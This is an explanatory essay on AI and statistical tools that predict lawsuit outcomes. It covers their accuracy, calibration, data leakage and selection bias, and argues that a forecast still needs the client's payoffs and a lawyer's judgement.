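# Can AI Predictions of Case Outcomes Replace Legal Judgement?

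## What an outcome prediction is and what lawyers use it for

Outcome prediction in law is the use of software to estimate how a lawsuit, or one step in it, will end. Lawyers have always made such estimates from experience, and several companies now sell them as percentages calculated from court records. Suppose a supplier is suing a former customer for $500,000. The customer offers $250,000 to settle, and the software estimates that the supplier has a 60% chance of winning at trial. The supplier wants to know whether to accept the offer.

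Many lawyers and software vendors regard the 60% figure as just one more piece of data for the lawyer to weigh before advising. Critics reply that such a number shapes the advice and sometimes is the advice, because few people ignore it once they have read it. Both sides can agree that the figure should make some difference, since nobody would pay for it otherwise. They disagree about what the lawyer still contributes after seeing it, and whether a lawyer working on the case would discover the error if the true chance were 40%.

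### The terms

An outcome prediction, such as the supplier's 60%, is a model's estimate of the probability that a case, claim or motion (a request for the judge to decide some point) will end in a given way. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023), a book chapter surveying the field, compares the method to an actuary's. The developer fits a statistical model to past court records. The lawyer enters the features of the new case, such as the court, the judge, the parties and the type of claim, and gets a forecast with a measure of its error.

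Legal judgement is a professional's weighing of law, facts, aims and risks to decide what to advise or do. A lawyer exercises it when telling the supplier to take the $250,000 because the company could not survive a loss. Lawyers also call a court's decision a "judgment", but "ruling" is clearer.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred cases a 60% chance of winning, about sixty of them should end in a win. A single case can't test calibration, because the supplier may lose at trial even if the 60% estimate was right.

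A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases, regardless of the details of any particular case. Paul Worth, then a global co-head of litigation at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, gave an example at a panel covered in Legal Futures' *From costs to validating advice*. In his example, the firm handles 100 mediations (settlement talks led by a neutral person), of which 70 settle on the day, 10 settle within a week and 20 do not settle. Worth said this does not mean the next client has an 80% chance of settling, but it would help to support the advice to mediate. A model that gave each of the 100 clients an 80% chance would be perfectly calibrated, because 80 of them settled, but it could not identify the 20 whose talks failed.

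### Forecasting a court and forecasting a person

Much of the evidence on how people use probabilities to make decisions concerns risk scores, which are a model's estimates of how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. In parts of the United States, judges receive a risk score with the file when deciding whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. Unlike the supplier's 60%, which is a forecast of a ruling, this score is a forecast of the defendant's conduct, and it goes to the judge who is about to rule.

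A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, so accuracy figures for risk scores don't apply to outcome predictions. The evidence about the people who use risk scores does apply, at least in part, to lawyers who use outcome predictions. Risk scores are the best-studied case of officials using a predicted probability to make decisions, because courts can record the score, what the judge did and whether the defendant came back. Researchers have no comparable record for lawyers, whose advice is confidential and whose cases mostly settle on confidential terms. The comparison is loose, because a judge at a bail hearing may have only minutes and has no client, while the supplier's lawyer has more time and must answer to a client. Evidence is also missing in both situations, since nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come back or how a court would have ruled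 in a case that settled.

### Kinds of tool

The simplest products report rates, such as how often a judge grants a certain motion. LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law, the three big legal research companies, calculate these rates from published rulings and dockets (courts' running lists of everything filed in a case). *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* notes that some of these products leave users to make their own forecast from the rate.

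In Solomonic's *Litigation analytics*, Edward Bird, chief executive of a London analytics company, gives the example of a judge in London's Commercial Court before whom just over 69% of applications for summary judgment (a ruling without a full trial) failed, compared with 31.5% across the court. A lawyer who sees those figures may well drop the application. The significance of the gap depends on the number of applications, which Bird does not give. Nathaniel Haas, a Los Angeles litigator, warns in Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* (2026) that such statistics may be worth little when they are based on a handful of rulings.

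Small samples are common. *Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World* (Celona, Heggemann and Seiver, 2025) cites a demonstration video from Lex Machina, an analytics company owned by LexisNexis, in which 149 past cases matched the example and 3 of them had gone to trial. Even the raw counts can be unreliable. The 2023 chapter cites a comparison of research products whose counts of one Texas federal judge's summary judgment opinions in patent cases ranged from 9 to 32.

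Differences between judges can also be smaller than a striking percentage suggests. Solomonic and the law firm HFW analysed twelve years of Commercial Court trial decisions, and according to Legal Futures' *Research highlights how even-handed Commercial Court judges are*, only one judge's record was more than two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the average. Chance alone would produce about one such record in a group of twenty or so judges. The analysis concerned which side wins at trial, so it doesn't refute the 69% figure for summary judgment, but it is a reason to ask what that figure is based on.

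Other products compute a probability for the case at hand. Pre/Dicta, described in LawSites' *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025), uses models trained on 15 million past federal cases, with 50 to 100 data points for each. These describe the parties, the law firms and the judge, including the judge's education, political affiliation and net worth. The output is a percentage for any of ten kinds of motion, or for the chance that the losing side will appeal and that the higher court will reverse. The founder speaks of finding "doppelganger" cases with a similar mix of parties, attorneys and judge; the forecast is not based mainly on legal precedent or the facts of the dispute.

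The user can also swap one law firm for another and compare the two percentages, which the company offers as a way to help choose counsel. The 2023 chapter gives a reason to distrust that use. A lawyer may win often because they turn down weak cases. The lawyer's name then predicts a win without causing it, and a client with a weak case who hires that lawyer gains much less than the percentages imply.

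A model can instead work from the text of the filings. The one in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses only documents filed before the outcome and estimates the probability of a win, a loss and a settlement. The outcomes of comparable earlier cases are its strongest signal, followed by the area of law and the types of parties. Including settlement matters because nearly all cases end that way, and the supplier's 60% applies only if the case doesn't settle.

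Predict.Law, a product for American personal injury firms, predicts how much money a client might be awarded. Stanford CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026) records a demonstration in which a lawyer uploads an intake form and medical records and, about ten seconds later, receives a "most likely award value" and a set of similar past cases. For an invented car-crash victim in Miami, the value was $133,000. The data cover more than 20,000 cases, about 70% of them verdicts and the rest published settlements. The model does not predict whether the defendant is legally responsible, so the $133,000 is what the claim might bring if it succeeds. To estimate what the claim is worth now, a lawyer would also need to account for the chance of losing.

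Finally, anyone can describe a case to a general language model such as ChatGPT and ask for the odds. The input is whatever the user types, and the output is prose, with a percentage if the user wants one. The answer may not be based on a count of past cases. Riehl (2026), in *Weighing the Odds With AI*, says that ChatGPT is not designed for case prediction, though the article appears on the site of Clio, which sells its own prediction products.

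The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution outside the courts, offers a more structured tool for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* dates the launch to March 2026. One party submits its materials and receives a simulated, non-binding decision with reasons. The party can argue with that decision, whereas a docket model would return a rate.

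Some software only does arithmetic on a lawyer's own forecasts. In the procedure Legal Dive describes, counsel estimates the chance of success at each step of the verdict form, and a program combines the estimates into a value for the claim.

### Who uses them, and for what

Lex Machina surveyed 207 American law firm professionals for a report it released in June 2026. LexisNexis reports that at firms with more than fifty attorneys, 86% of respondents had used legal analytics in their litigation practice and 88% agreed that clients expect it. At smaller firms, the shares were 44% and 55%. In the company's first survey, in 2018, 38% of respondents used analytics in their daily work.

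These numbers overstate the use of outcome predictions, because "analytics" includes counts of a judge's past rulings as well as probabilities for live cases. Every respondent also agreed that the tools add value to their practice, but fewer than half of those at small firms reported using them, so their agreement seems to reflect goodwill toward the tools more than experience with them.

Law firms are less enthusiastic about prediction itself. Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool* reports a survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 American firms in the first quarter of 2026. Asked whether AI could accurately predict the results of cases, 62% said yes, with some limitations, 17% said no and 21% were unsure. Lawyers at these firms more often use a language model to confirm their strategic thinking or find weaknesses in it than to calculate the chance of winning.

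In a 2025 survey reported by the Law Gazette, 24 of the 138 London litigators (17%) who answered a question about their use of AI said they used it to profile judges. In a 2025 Norton Rose Fulbright survey of in-house lawyers, 35% of respondents said they used "AI or predictive analytics" to address litigation, though that phrase could also cover many uses other than forecasting.

Celona and colleagues found "little to no evidence" that lawyers use AI to predict outcomes in the way its promoters describe. They have a stake too, since they work in decision analysis, a rival method, and one of them is at a company that sells software for it. Their finding and Lex Machina's 86% can both be true if most of what lawyers call analytics is counting rather than predicting.

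Lawyers, mediators and insurers use outcome predictions at different stages of a case. Predict.Law's chief executive, Pat Wilburn, says firms use its product to decide whether to accept, decline or defer new clients. Haas's firm consults analytics on motions to dismiss, class certification, summary judgment and appeals, and when helping clients judge their exposure in settlement. Mediators use Pre/Dicta to bring both sides' expectations closer to the record, LawSites reports, and insurers use it to assess claims early. An early assessment can also help an insurer set its reserve, the money it holds back for an expected payout, though direct evidence of insurers setting reserves by outcome prediction is hard to find. Firms also use the data outside live cases. Those of every size in the Lex Machina survey named pitching to clients and showing expertise as their leading business use of it.

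Litigation funders pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds, so they have a direct reason to want the odds. Freund's *Key Takeaways from LFJ's Virtual Town Hall* summarises a February 2025 event at which a co-founder of the vendor Theo AI described two uses: a quick screen for fatal flaws before anyone spends time on a case, and a last check before the funder commits the money. David Perla of Burford Capital, one of the largest funders, is less impressed. "You still have to read the case," he says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Helps Litigation Funders Mine Court Dockets for Legal Gold*.

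### The "only data" position

Lawyers who use these tools also describe them as one input to their decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The AI Docket* (2025), a law firm's article on litigation strategy, calls AI estimates of case outcomes "just another piece of information attorneys may use—or not use". Haas says lawyers can use analytics to reassure a client that a motion is worth bringing, but that analytics alone never determine strategy. Vendors describe the tools similarly. Riehl calls AI prediction "a support tool, not a substitute for legal judgment", and Wilburn says of Predict.Law that "we are not autonomously making legal decisions".

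Vendors have commercial reasons to describe their products this way. Their customers are lawyers, who are unlikely to buy a product that promises to replace them. The description also places responsibility for wrong predictions on the lawyer. Wilburn gave it when asked what happens if a wrong prediction leads to a malpractice claim, answering that Predict.Law licenses a tool to licensed attorneys. Lawyers also have an interest in this position, because they charge for their judgement and don't want a subscription to be seen as a substitute. These incentives don't make the position false, but the people who state it most often would probably do so whether or not it was true.

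Some of their own stories are also hard to reconcile with it. In the same Stanford CodeX session, Wilburn quoted an attorney who, on getting an email about a $173,000 lead, would drop everything, call the client and send an engagement letter. That lawyer still decides whether to take the case, but chooses whom to call based on the number. Clients can also get a forecast without a lawyer. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that clients who use AI arrive with unrealistic expectations of their claims and second-guess their counsel more often. Even if a lawyer treats the figure as one input among many, the client may not, and it is the client who has to accept or refuse the offer.

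Bird, the chief executive of Solomonic, which sells such figures, concedes the risk. Bird writes that once the data suggest a 70% chance of success, that chance "can become a fait accompli", and that claims with low odds may never reach a court. Bird recommends that lawyers treat the figure as a starting point and adjust it for the particulars of the case. But on the panel where Worth described the hundred mediations, Belinda Hollway, London head of the class action firm Scott + Scott, wondered whether years of practice and gut instinct were really better than the data.

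## How accurate the predictions are

The 60% prediction in the supplier's case is a different kind of information from the facts in the file, such as the date of the contract and the size of the unpaid invoice. It summarises how other cases ended, and it depends on which cases the model used and what data it had about them.

Suppose a developer has records of 100 supply disputes that went to trial, and suppliers won 60 of them. A model that uses only the type of dispute gives every supplier a 60% chance of winning. A second model also uses whether the customer complained about the goods in writing before refusing to pay. Suppliers won 40 of the 50 cases without a complaint and 20 of the 50 with one, so this model gives each supplier either an 80% or a 40% chance. Both models are perfectly calibrated. If the customer in the present case complained, 60% and 40% both correctly summarize the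 past cases, but 40% is much more useful to the supplier.

Besides being calibrated, a good model therefore has to separate cases that end in a win from those that don't. Researchers and vendors usually report this as accuracy, the share of test cases in which the outcome the model gave the highest probability actually occurred.

### What "85% accurate" can hide

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what a program would score by always predicting the most common outcome. If judges deny 85 of every 100 motions of a certain kind, a program that always predicts denial is 85% accurate, but it is useless to a lawyer because it never identifies any of the 15 motions that succeed.

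Guessing that the US Supreme Court will reverse the lower court is usually right, because the Court mostly agrees to review rulings that the justices suspect are wrong. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, tested a forecasting model on 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. The Court reversed the lower court in 41 of them, so guessing "reverse" every time would have been right in 73% of cases. The best players of FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the Court's rulings, get up to 85% of cases right, according to its founder in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). This takes skill, but with a reversal rate like that of the 2024 term, it is about 12 percentage points better than always guessing "reverse", rather than the 35 points that a comparison with a coin toss would suggest.

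In June 2026 the National Law Review published an experiment in which lawyers uploaded the documents from one pending Supreme Court case to three legal AI platforms. All three forecast a reversal. The lawyers rightly presented this as a demonstration rather than a benchmark, because the Court reverses in most of the cases it decides, and three programs using only that base rate would also have agreed.

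Leakage, where a model is given information that existed only once the outcome was known, is harder to spot. Suppose a model can correctly predict 60% of cases from what the parties knew beforehand. A researcher tests it on the text of 100 published rulings, 25 of which contain a phrase that gives away the result. The model gets those 25 right by matching the phrase, and it gets 45 of the other 75 right (60%). The researcher reports 70% accuracy, but a lawyer using the same model on a live case can expect 60%.

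*Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) draws on a review by Medvedeva and colleagues of papers that claimed to predict court rulings. The vast majority of these papers had not tried to forecast anything, and many had used the text of the final ruling as input. Accuracy was much lower in the few that made real forecasts. Deleting the verdict from a ruling's text doesn't fully hide the outcome, because judges write their account of the facts after reaching a decision and tend to select the facts that support it.

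Researchers have often tried to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights since at least 2016, when Aletras and colleagues did so from text. In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues gave their models documents from before the ruling instead of summaries from after it, and performance dropped. Information about the outcome in the later summaries may not explain the whole drop, since the early documents also lack some of the information that the court later relied on.

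Third, the cases with rulings are a selected sample, because they include only the disputes that both sides chose to fight. Suppose 100 suppliers bring claims like the one here. Seventy settle, and suppliers win 18 of the 30 that go to trial, so a model trained on those rulings would estimate a win rate of 60%. But customers with hopeless defences have the most reason to pay early, so perhaps 50 of the 70 settled claims would have won at trial. The win rate across all 100 claims would then be 68%. If mainly weak claims settled, for small sums, the 60% estimate would be too high instead. Nobody can check which way the error runs, because no court ruled on the 70 settled claims.

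Priest and Klein gave the classic account of this selection in 1984. In their model, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides disagree about the plaintiff's chances by enough to outweigh the savings from settling. Such disagreement is most likely in close cases, so rulings would come disproportionately from the cases that are hardest to predict.

### Giveaway phrases in an employment tribunal

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect of leakage on predictions for one court. They took 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and discrimination, and divided them into 33,158 claims. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of its facts, then predicted a win, a loss or some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. The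 prompt that produced the summaries was meant to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers still found clues to it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter.

The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Each possible outcome gets a score that combines how often the model was right when it predicted that outcome with the share of cases with that outcome that it predicted correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, with every outcome counting equally. A program that predicted a loss for every claim would therefore score only about 0.22, even though it would be right almost half the time.

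The best model scored 0.62, while two legal experts, both doctoral students specialising in employment law, scored about 0.51. The model and the experts worked from the same summaries, which averaged only about 80 words. A lawyer with a client would have much more information.

Watson and colleagues then looked for what produced the 0.62 score. One of their best models used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A new model given only those 200 phrases scored 0.56, which still beat the experts. But when the researchers retrained the original model without them, its score fell by less than 0.01. They conclude that models will use such phrases when they are available, but that published rulings can still be used for prediction once those phrases are removed.

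The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's labels matched a law professor's independent labels only 53% of the time and a doctoral candidate's 67% of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, so it could well appear on the form that starts the case. Some of the 0.56 may therefore come from legitimate information, and some of the score after cleaning may come from leakage that the list missed. Using documents that existed before the ruling would be safer, but researchers in the UK can rarely get them.

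### 102,721 American lawsuits

Researchers in the United States can get them, and *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* describes a test that avoids most of these problems. Lera, Firouzi, Habshush and Mahari took a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of twelve states. The cases contained 835,190 filings and orders. Their model makes a new forecast each time a document is added, using only the record up to that point. They trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, much as a law firm would apply a product built on past cases to new ones.

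To make a forecast, the system has a language model answer a fixed set of questions about each document, such as who the parties are, what they want and whether a motion is pending. It also converts the text into numbers so that similar documents get similar numbers. It then finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 closest cases that had ended before the new one began, and calculates how often plaintiffs won them. A statistical model combines these rates with the other information to estimate the chances that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle.

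The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%. A simpler model, which had the basic features of the case but no information about the facts, similar cases, judges or law firms, reached 58%. Most of the improvement over always guessing settlement therefore came from information a lawyer could find on the docket, such as the court, the area of law, the type of parties and the rulings on earlier motions.

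The 61% is an average over forecasts whose accuracy varied widely with the model's confidence. When the model gave the plaintiff a more than 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time; for losses predicted with the same confidence, the figure was 95%. That is impressive given that lawyers' own forecasts are often poorly calibrated, but only about one forecast in twenty was this confident. In the middle of the range, about half the forecasts were right. The model also predicted too few wins. When it predicted a win, it was right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win, so a plaintiff needn't be too discouraged by a different prediction.

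Confident forecasts of a loss should be read with caution because many settlements are private and appear on the docket only as dismissals, which the researchers had to code as losses for the plaintiff. Settlements make up 34% of their sample, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the share at about two-thirds. A plaintiff who settled privately may therefore be recorded as having lost, and a lawyer who reads "95% loss" as "95% chance of getting nothing" could give bad advice.

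A model's accuracy also depends on where its training data comes from. When Lera and colleagues trained their model on one group of states and tested it on another, it was right 54% of the time. A firm whose local courts are missing from a product's data should expect accuracy closer to 54% than to the headline figure.

### Why more information often doesn't help

To compare easy and hard cases, Lera and colleagues measured how uncertain each forecast was using entropy, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on one outcome and high when it spreads the probability out. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where each outcome's probability is multiplied by its natural logarithm, the results are added up and the sign is reversed. With three possible outcomes, entropy ranges from 0, when one outcome has a probability of 100%, to 1.10, when each has a probability of a third. A forecast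 of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80.

Entropy can show uncertainty that a single percentage hides. Suppose the model gives the supplier's case a 50% chance of settling, a 30% chance of a win and a 20% chance of a loss. If the case doesn't settle, the supplier wins 30 times out of 50, which is the 60% that the lawyer saw. The entropy of the full forecast is 1.03, close to the maximum. A product that displays only the 60% doesn't show that its model can barely predict how the case will end.

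Lera and colleagues sorted the test documents by entropy into fifteen groups of equal size and compared the full model with the simpler one. In the easiest group the two rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the hardest group they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the simpler model was right slightly more often. Reading the facts, finding similar cases and looking up the judge and the law firms improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points in the easy and medium groups, but did not improve it in the hardest.

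One possible explanation is that the law doesn't settle the hardest disputes, so reasonable judges could rule either way. Another is that the record lacks the deciding information, such as what a witness will admit under questioning. The data can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters to a lawyer, who may be able to find out what the witness will admit.

Part of the result also follows from how the groups were defined. A case counts as hard when the full model is still uncertain after using all its information. If the extra information had made the model confident, the case would have been placed in an easier group. The finding still suggests that when a forecast is uncertain, buying a more elaborate model of the same kind won't help much, but it doesn't rule out that further information would.

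Forecasts did not improve as a case went on, even though each filing added to the record. Among cases of the same final length, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. Across all cases, it rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to about 0.88 for the latest, because clear cases tend to end early and the late documents come mostly from uncertain ones. The longer cases were already harder to predict at the first filing.

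A lawyer should be careful about concluding that waiting is pointless. The system leaves out exhibits, which contain much of the evidence, and has no access to what the parties learn in private. Someone who has read the emails that the other side had to hand over may know far more in the second year than in the first, even if the system has little new information to use.

Settlements were most common at intermediate levels of uncertainty. About a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate entropy (a measure of the forecast's uncertainty) and fell to about a third among the most uncertain forecasts. Lera and colleagues suggest that very clear cases often end without a real contest, because the defendant never responds or the court dismisses a weak claim, while the two sides in very uncertain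 cases may disagree too much to settle. Some of the pattern comes from the measure itself. A forecast with maximum entropy gives settlement a one-in-three chance by definition, and a nearly certain forecast usually predicts a win or a loss.

### Does it help to know the judge?

Some vendors put great weight on the judge's identity. In the American data, the records of judges and law firms added little accuracy once the model had the facts and the outcomes of similar cases. The influence of judges and firms may already show up in those outcomes, so this doesn't mean every judge would rule the same way.

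Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found a much larger effect in French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on a single judge's past rulings reached F1 scores of up to 93%, against 83% for a general model trained on at least twenty times as many rulings. French law gives judges a list of factors to consider in these cases but no method for weighing them, which leaves plenty of room for personal habits. The base rate is also high, since 67% of the rulings favoured the mother. The information about each case came from the court's own decision, so leakage could have inflated the scores of both kinds of model. A judge's record is probably most useful where the law leaves the choice largely to the judge and that judge has decided many similar cases. It would probably be much less useful in a commercial dispute before a judge who has heard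 only four of them.

### The Supreme Court as a test

Researchers have tested forecasts on the US Supreme Court for longer than on any other court, because its rulings are public and thousands of people try to guess them. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al., 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of 83 law professors and appellate lawyers for the term that began in 2002. The model used six general features of each case, such as the type of parties and the court it came from, and ignored the specific law and facts. It predicted 75% of the cases correctly, while the experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time. Taking a vote among the experts on each case raised their accuracy to 66%.

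That model applied only to one group of nine justices. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman built a model that could work for any period. They tested it on nearly two centuries of rulings, and it correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual votes.

Stiglitz trained a large language model on the briefs, lower court rulings and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The model gave a probability for each justice's vote, and a simulation combined the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case. Stiglitz tested it on the 2024 term, along with versions of the older models for comparison.

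| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| Six-fact model from 2004, adapted | 72% | 68% |
| General model from 2016 | 75% | 68% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | about 80% |

The older models look much less impressive when compared with the lazy guess. The language model clearly outperformed them, and it beat the human crowd at predicting case outcomes, though not individual votes. Both results are possible because a case needs only a majority, so a model can misjudge three justices in a unanimous case and still name the winner. Legalytics, a newsletter about court statistics, points out that a model can also get eight votes right in a 5–4 case and still get the winner wrong.

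The comparison slightly favors the people in the league, who could read commentary and change their predictions until shortly before the ruling. The model's prediction was final at the end of oral argument.

But 56 cases is a small sample. The model got 46 right, and the crowd's 76% accuracy would give about 43, a difference of roughly three cases. That could easily be luck, as could a fair part of the model's five-case lead over always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz urges caution for the same reason and has been posting live forecasts for the following term, which is a better test than any reanalysis of old cases. Live forecasts would also rule out leakage from the other language models Stiglitz used to extract information from the briefs. If any of those models had been trained on text written after the rulings, the information they extracted could have included hints of the outcome.

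Most of the model's errors came in cases where the Court upheld the lower court. It recognised only 7 of those 15 cases, but was right in 39 of the 41 cases where the Court reversed. It seems to have predicted reversal, the more common outcome, whenever the signals were weak. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 6 of 10 cases on criminal procedure to 11 of 12 on the powers of courts. The overall accuracy of 82% is therefore a poor guide for a client defending a lower court's ruling in a criminal case.

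The model's probabilities were fairly good. Across all the votes, the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency averaged about six percentage points. Stiglitz also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for predicting reversal with certainty every time. Giving every vote the 65% base rate of reversal would have scored about 0.23, so the model also beats this stronger baseline, but by a smaller margin.

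### Asking a language model directly

Most lawyers who want a forecast from a language model will describe the case and ask for one. Stiglitz mentions a 2026 test by Haim and colleagues in which several general models, given suitable prompts, correctly predicted the outcomes of between 76% and 82% of the cases from the 2023 term. These figures are hard to interpret because a model's training data may have included information about old cases. Watson and colleagues warn that a model may therefore be repeating a known outcome instead of predicting it.

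In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) largely avoided the problem by asking GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case from a recent term, which began in October 2025. They found that the models predicted some things with "surprising accuracy", but that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success with individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case.

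In a hypothetical term of ten cases, the six conservative justices outvote the three liberals in five, and all nine justices vote for the conservative side in the other five. A program that predicts the same 6–3 split every time gets 75 of the 90 votes right, or 83%, without using any information from the briefs. It also names the winner in all ten cases. Its forecasts would not help a lawyer who wanted to know which arguments might win over the three liberals.

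The four models did make this kind of mistake, predicting too many ideologically divided rulings, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. A lawyer's work often makes a difference in such cases, because a lawyer can raise a technical argument but has no control over the justices' politics.

All four models are now out of date, and newer ones may well do better. A more informative test would count how many of the votes that cross ideological lines a model predicts correctly, since raw accuracy alone won't show whether the newer models are better.

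### Which forecasts deserve reliance

Near-certain forecasts are the most reliable, provided that the developer tested the model on cases later than those it was trained on and used only documents from before the outcome. Such forecasts are a small minority in ordinary civil litigation, and many are likely to be for cases in which a lawyer hardly needs help, such as a claim that the defendant never answers.

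Reliability also varies by type of case. In the American data, tort cases (claims for injury or other harm, such as those from car accidents) were the most predictable, and state courts were more predictable than federal ones. Business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least predictable. Cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than those involving individuals or government bodies. Together with a few other characteristics, these differences explain about 35% of the variation in uncertainty, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that an insurer with thousands of car accident claims has better reason to trust a model than a company with a single patent dispute does.

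Software can also do well on narrower questions when it has all the relevant information. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the US Social Security Administration, which uses a simple model to find flaws in its benefits decisions, such as a refusal that fails to address a medical condition the applicant raised. An appeal would almost certainly send that decision back, and the software can find the flaw using only the application and the decision. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge may consider thousands of pages of evidence and question the people involved, and a forecasting model has little of this information.

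The supplier's case has few of the features that make a forecast reliable. It is a dispute between two companies, the estimate is in the middle of the range, and the outcome may depend on documents the model never processed. The 60% is a reasonable starting point if the vendor can show that its forecasts are calibrated for similar cases in the same courts. But if a lawyer has a specific reason to think the true figure is 40%, the model's estimate is weak evidence that the lawyer is wrong.

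## Why a probability does not settle what to do

Suppose the forecast that the supplier has a 60% chance of winning is exactly right. A win brings in $500,000, so a trial is worth $300,000 on average before costs, compared with the $250,000 on offer. With this same forecast, the supplier should probably refuse the offer if the trial would cost it $30,000, but accept if the trial would cost $80,000.

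The best argument that a prediction is only data starts from the fact that a person making a decision needs to know both how likely each outcome is and what it would be worth to them, which economists call its payoff. A forecasting model supplies the probabilities but not the payoffs. Until someone else supplies those, even a perfectly accurate forecast of 60% doesn't show which choice is better.

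### Working out what an outcome is worth

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build a mathematical model on this distinction in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In standard decision theory, a person chooses an action x, and the payoff u(x, θ) depends on x and on something the person doesn't know yet, θ, such as how the court will rule. A prediction gives better probabilities for θ, and the person picks the action with the highest average payoff. The standard theory assumes that the person already knows u. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that people have to work out u, which takes time and effort, and they call this work "judgment".

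*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse it. If software estimates a 10% chance of fraud, the bank has to compare the cost of turning away an honest customer with the cost of paying a thief. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, adds that economists and computer scientists almost always assume that the decision maker knows such costs, and calls the assumption highly unrealistic.

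"Judgment" in this sense is much narrower than legal judgement. A litigator who reads the file and concludes that the client will probably win is making a prediction, and the software competes directly with that. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that people use the word for two things, and calls one of them preference-setting, meaning the choice of goals and payoffs. The argument from payoffs covers only preference-setting, and the preferences that count are the client's. The client usually also has the right to decide whether to settle. So the argument shows that a person has to add goals and payoffs to the forecast, but that person need not be a lawyer.

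A lawyer can still help clients find out what they want. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes another model, in which people learn a payoff only by living through the situation. Someone who has never been to trial may not know how much they would hate two days of cross-examination, but a lawyer who has taken fifty clients through it has a fair idea. An insurer that goes to trial every month doesn't need this help because it already knows what a trial is like.

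Some products, such as Predict.Law, estimate how much money a claim would bring, so it isn't quite true that models supply only probabilities. The model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* fits that description better, because it counts any judgment for the plaintiff as a win, whatever the amount. A vendor could predict the award and the legal costs too, but the software would still lack a measure of how much that money matters to the particular client.

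*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) notes in a summary of this work that a decision also requires a set of possible actions. Besides accepting or refusing, the supplier could ask for $300,000, or take $200,000 and a new supply contract, an option that a model forecasting rulings doesn't generate.

### One offer and two right answers

A larger claim shows how much the payoffs can matter. A plaintiff is suing for $1,000,000, and finishing the case would cost the plaintiff $150,000. Each side pays its own costs, whoever wins. The defendant offers $400,000 to settle, and the software forecasts a 60% chance that the plaintiff will win.

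Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives the usual way to value the trial: multiply the award by the chance of winning it, then subtract the cost of the trial. Here that is 60% of $1,000,000 minus $150,000, or $450,000, which is $50,000 more than the offer. The same arithmetic gives the chance of winning at which trial and settlement are worth the same:

break-even probability = (offer + remaining costs) / award = ($400,000 + $150,000) / $1,000,000 = 55%

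Suppose the claim belongs to a litigation funder with hundreds of cases. Its wins and losses largely average out, so it can be risk-neutral, caring only about the average return. It refuses the offer when the forecast is 60%. If the forecast were 52%, the trial would be worth only $370,000 and the funder would accept.

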